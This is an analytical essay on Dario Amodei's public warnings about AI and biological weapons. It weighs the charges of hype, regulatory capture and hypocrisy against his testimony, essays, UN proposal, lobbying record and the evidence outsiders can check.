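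The biological warning has been expensive for Anthropic, which makes it harder to explain as advertising than Amodei's broader predictions. Fable 5's broad block on biology questions kept the model from many of the scientists most likely to pay for it. Amodei wrote in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. By contrast, his frequent prediction that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" sounds impressive and does not oblige Anthropic to restrict anything.

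Other critics think Anthropic wants rules that its competitors would struggle to meet. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. A month later, responding to an Anthropic report about a cyberattack, Yann LeCun said people were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that regulation would wipe out open models. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was known for its open-weight models. Hawley's questions in 2023 about Google's stake in Anthropic came from a similar worry about a few companies controlling AI.

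Compulsory testing favours large companies, because a test costs about the same whoever pays for it. The Active Site trial cost roughly $2 million. If the law required a trial at that price for each new model, each trial would cost 0.4 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 40 per cent for one that takes in $5 million.

The laws Anthropic has supported mostly avoid this problem. Amodei says the California and New York laws exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This overstates the California exemption, since that law still puts lighter duties on smaller developers of frontier models. But neither law would do much to keep a start-up out of the market.

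Open-weight developers have more to complain about, and some of them, like Meta and Alibaba, are too large for such exemptions. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic could withdraw Claude if ordered to, but an open-weight developer could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded. The rule would therefore suit Anthropic commercially, even if Amodei proposed it purely for the public's benefit. But the difficulty of recalling an open-weight model is a real safety problem regardless of Anthropic's commercial interest.

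### Why build it at all?

The third objection is that someone who believes the danger is real should not be building the technology. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg, quoting companies' past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and told them to "stand by your words" and pause. According to Common Dreams, he also mentioned a new study in which scientists had used AI to create viruses, and warned that such work could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. Common Dreams also reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused the people building AI of "gambling with our lives".

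Amodei anticipated this objection in his 2023 written testimony, where he asked why he would develop AI if he believed the risks were so severe, and gave three answers.

Amodei began with the benefits, such as faster progress on cancer treatments, cheaper energy and better education. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he adds that he would not have founded Anthropic if he did not believe AI's benefits could outweigh its risks. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks building a dangerous technology is always wrong, since people accept dangers from medicines and aircraft. But his written answer holds only "if we can mitigate the risks", which his critics doubt. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic has to build AI when other companies could provide much the same benefits.

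Amodei's next answer was that if the United States gave up AI, it would hand the technology's power to adversaries who do not share its values. This is an argument against a whole country stopping on its own, but it barely applies to one company stopping, because OpenAI and Google would carry on. He addressed that case in January 2026, when he wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He may well be right, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

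Finally, he argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier can develop them and warn others early. Events since 2023 have given this argument some support. Anthropic could study its unreleased models without their safeguards, and it developed filters that other companies could learn from. This justifies having advanced models to study, but it justifies selling them to millions of people only if the sales pay for the research, which is presumably part of his reasoning.

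All three answers address only the charge that he should not be building AI. To answer the complaints about advertising and competition, he would need evidence that Anthropic's warnings are accurate and its proposed rules are fair.

### What he has said about biology since 2023

The January 2026 essay contains Amodei's fullest public argument about biological weapons. In 2023 he had spoken almost entirely about ability. In the essay he added that ability and motive rarely go together. Someone with the training to cause a pandemic probably has a good career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed person who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei feared that AI would give the disturbed person the trained person's abilities.

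He was also more definite about what AI could do. He wrote that LLMs were approaching the knowledge needed to make and use a biological weapon from start to finish, and might already have it. He thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help, through the whole process, someone whose degree was in a science or technical subject other than biology. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that LLMs might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

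He did not say in that passage what counted as success, so it is hard to compare his figure with published trials. The Active Site trial, published the following month, was consistent with a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory, but not with a tripling. He also wrote that by the end of 2023 LLMs were "clearly" providing information beyond what Google could for some steps. That claim is stronger than the public evidence from the time, since neither of the controlled trials published in January 2024 found a significant benefit.

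Amodei thought the best objection, which he had rarely heard, was that few of the people who might want to carry out an attack would actually try. The work could take months, even with an AI's help, and most disturbed people might not have the patience. He accepted that this might keep the public safe for a while, and said he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became widely possible. But he considered it "very flimsy protection", because small risks add up over several years. He gave no probability, but a 2 per cent chance of a major attack each year, for example, would mean a chance of nearly 10 per cent over five years.

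His timeline has been less consistent. In January he wrote that models might already have the necessary knowledge. In June, after Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model posed serious risks to cybersecurity, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". Perhaps he was referring to the models' knowledge in January and to its effects in June, but he did not explain the difference.

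| Occasion | What he said about the danger | When he expected it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, July 2023 | A "substantial risk" if there were no adequate safeguards | Two to three years | Compulsory tests that a model must pass before release |
| Essay, January 2026 | Models were near the necessary knowledge, or might already have it | Now or soon, though an attack might come later | Openness about testing first, with a specific law on biological weapons perhaps soon |
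| Essay, June 2026 | Biological risks would follow those in cybersecurity | "Soon" | Compulsory outside testing, and power to block a release |
| UN Security Council, September 2026 | Misuse by bioterrorists was one of AI's two main risks | Extremely capable AI in one or two years, or less | An international ban on using AI to make biological weapons |

Amodei's proposed remedies changed more than his warning did. He asked for compulsory tests in 2023, settled for transparency in January 2026 and returned to compulsory tests in June. In his June essay, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. Anthropic had therefore concluded that transparency was the right approach "at that time". The argument is sensible, but it omits that he asked Congress for compulsory tests in July 2023.

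He has also changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 he wrote that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", although he thought restricting China's access to chips could give democracies time to slow down slightly. By September he was asking the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. A critic might see opportunism in these changes, but he could equally have become more worried as the models improved.

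### The proposal to the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, Amodei spoke by video to the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He thought such dangers were serious enough to concern the Council, not only ministries of technology or the economy.

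In January, Amodei wrote that he was sceptical about most international cooperation on AI but that biological weapons might be an exception, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". That shared interest makes agreement more likely than it would be on military AI, for example, where governments hope to gain an advantage.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing and producing these weapons by any method, but it has no system of inspections. A new ban would therefore add the most if it required governments to take specific steps, such as making AI developers test their models and keep safeguards on them. Terrorists would not obey a treaty, but AI companies in countries that signed it would have to obey the resulting laws. China might sign, so this proposal would be hard to dismiss as a way to burden only Anthropic's American competitors.

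### Has Anthropic lobbied for what he says he wants?

A company's lobbying can show what it wants more reliably than its chief executive's essays. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a billionaire-backed political action committee, planned to spend on candidates who want lighter regulation. Anthropic's donation is consistent with Amodei's public statements, but it does not show whether the company wants the rules for safety or for commercial advantage.

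Other evidence fits less well. In October 2026, Senator Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearing, and Senator Warren wrote to the Trump administration about rules it had drafted in May. According to 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese report on the letter, the draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, then 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The senators cited press reports that officials made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

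If those reports are right, Anthropic opposed a plan that resembled Amodei's own proposals. It might have objected to the length of the delay or some other detail and still supported compulsory testing. Either way, the episode counts against the view that Anthropic wants heavy regulation to hurt its rivals, because a company with that aim should have welcomed the draft. It better supports the view that Anthropic is less committed to strict rules than Amodei sounds.

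Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, raised the same doubt. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's published ideas into legal language and did not include everything it would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people will take it as the company's request. This seems right, since congressional staff often start from such drafts.

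### Senator Moreno's letter and the opposite complaint

On 5 October 2026, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Moreno could not understand how the company could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue.

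Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly". He also cited Coxon's resignation and Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He called such comments "panic-inducing" and said they left out how AI could defend Americans against the same threats. He wanted Amodei to talk more about national security and improvements to people's lives. 李 reports no reply from Amodei.

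The letter identifies a real tension, but Moreno's remedy would make it worse. American law requires companies to disclose important risks before they sell shares. A company that privately believed its product might cause a catastrophe but told investors only about the benefits would be misleading them. The timing also gives little support to the idea that Amodei invented the dangers for the share offering, since he had warned the Senate about biological weapons more than three years earlier.

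However, Anthropic's public offering has made the contrast between his words and his business more visible. Tech Brew pointed out that Anthropic filed confidentially for the offering on 1 June and three days later called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted that the public filing came only weeks after his essay in favour of slowing down. On 27 October, Senator Warren asked Amodei whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how the money from the offering would affect the risks, according to 杨's *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (2026).

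Other critics complain that Anthropic does not act on its own warnings, which is nearly the opposite of Moreno's complaint. Sanders argued in his August letter that AI had already reached the critical level at which companies had promised to stop. Coxon, whose resignation Moreno treated as a source of alarm, had accused AI developers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. National Memo's opinion piece *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* (2026) complained that Anthropic was rushing to sell shares while OpenAI was delaying its own offering until the following year.

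Moreno wanted Amodei to sound less worried, while Sanders wanted him to stand by his words and pause. Sanders's complaint is harder to answer because it accepts the warning and judges the company by it. But the warning could be true even if the company were hypocritical, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes.

### What can outsiders check?

Motive matters most when people have to take a claim on trust. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, then hears an expert warn about it. If the expert would give that warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, the listener's estimate should rise to about 69 per cent. If the warning comes from a seller who would also give it 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real, but 60 per cent of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise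 only to about 27 per cent. The seller's warning is weaker evidence, but it still makes the danger somewhat more likely than the listener first thought.

Amodei's rivals joined him in the June 2026 letter about synthetic DNA, but their agreement does little to address the concern about his commercial interest, because they sell AI too. Bengio's and Russell's support in 2023 does more to address that concern, although neither is a biologist.

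Independent researchers can check some parts of the claim without trusting Anthropic. They can test public models on biology questions, compare novices who use AI with novices who don't, and examine any open-weight model as closely as they like. They can also test whether DNA sellers check their orders. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 sellers filled a test order for genetic material from a dangerous virus. However, researchers may need a company's permission to test a closed model without its safeguards, as Active Site did.

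Other parts rest mainly on what Anthropic chooses to publish. These include the details of the 2023 red teaming, the "doubling or tripling" figure, many of the tests behind its judgement of Mythos 5.1, and the share of dangerous requests that its filters miss. The five cases of possible weapons-related research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also rest mainly on its account. Outside experts commented on them in the press, but only Anthropic had the users' full conversations. Its account is plausible, and it included failures of its filters, which a company interested only in publicity might have left out.

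Members of Congress have had trouble getting such records. In September 2026, Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to Amodei that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested about several cybersecurity incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar 2026). A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to reply. Casar later complained more broadly about biological weapons, telling Common Dreams that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".
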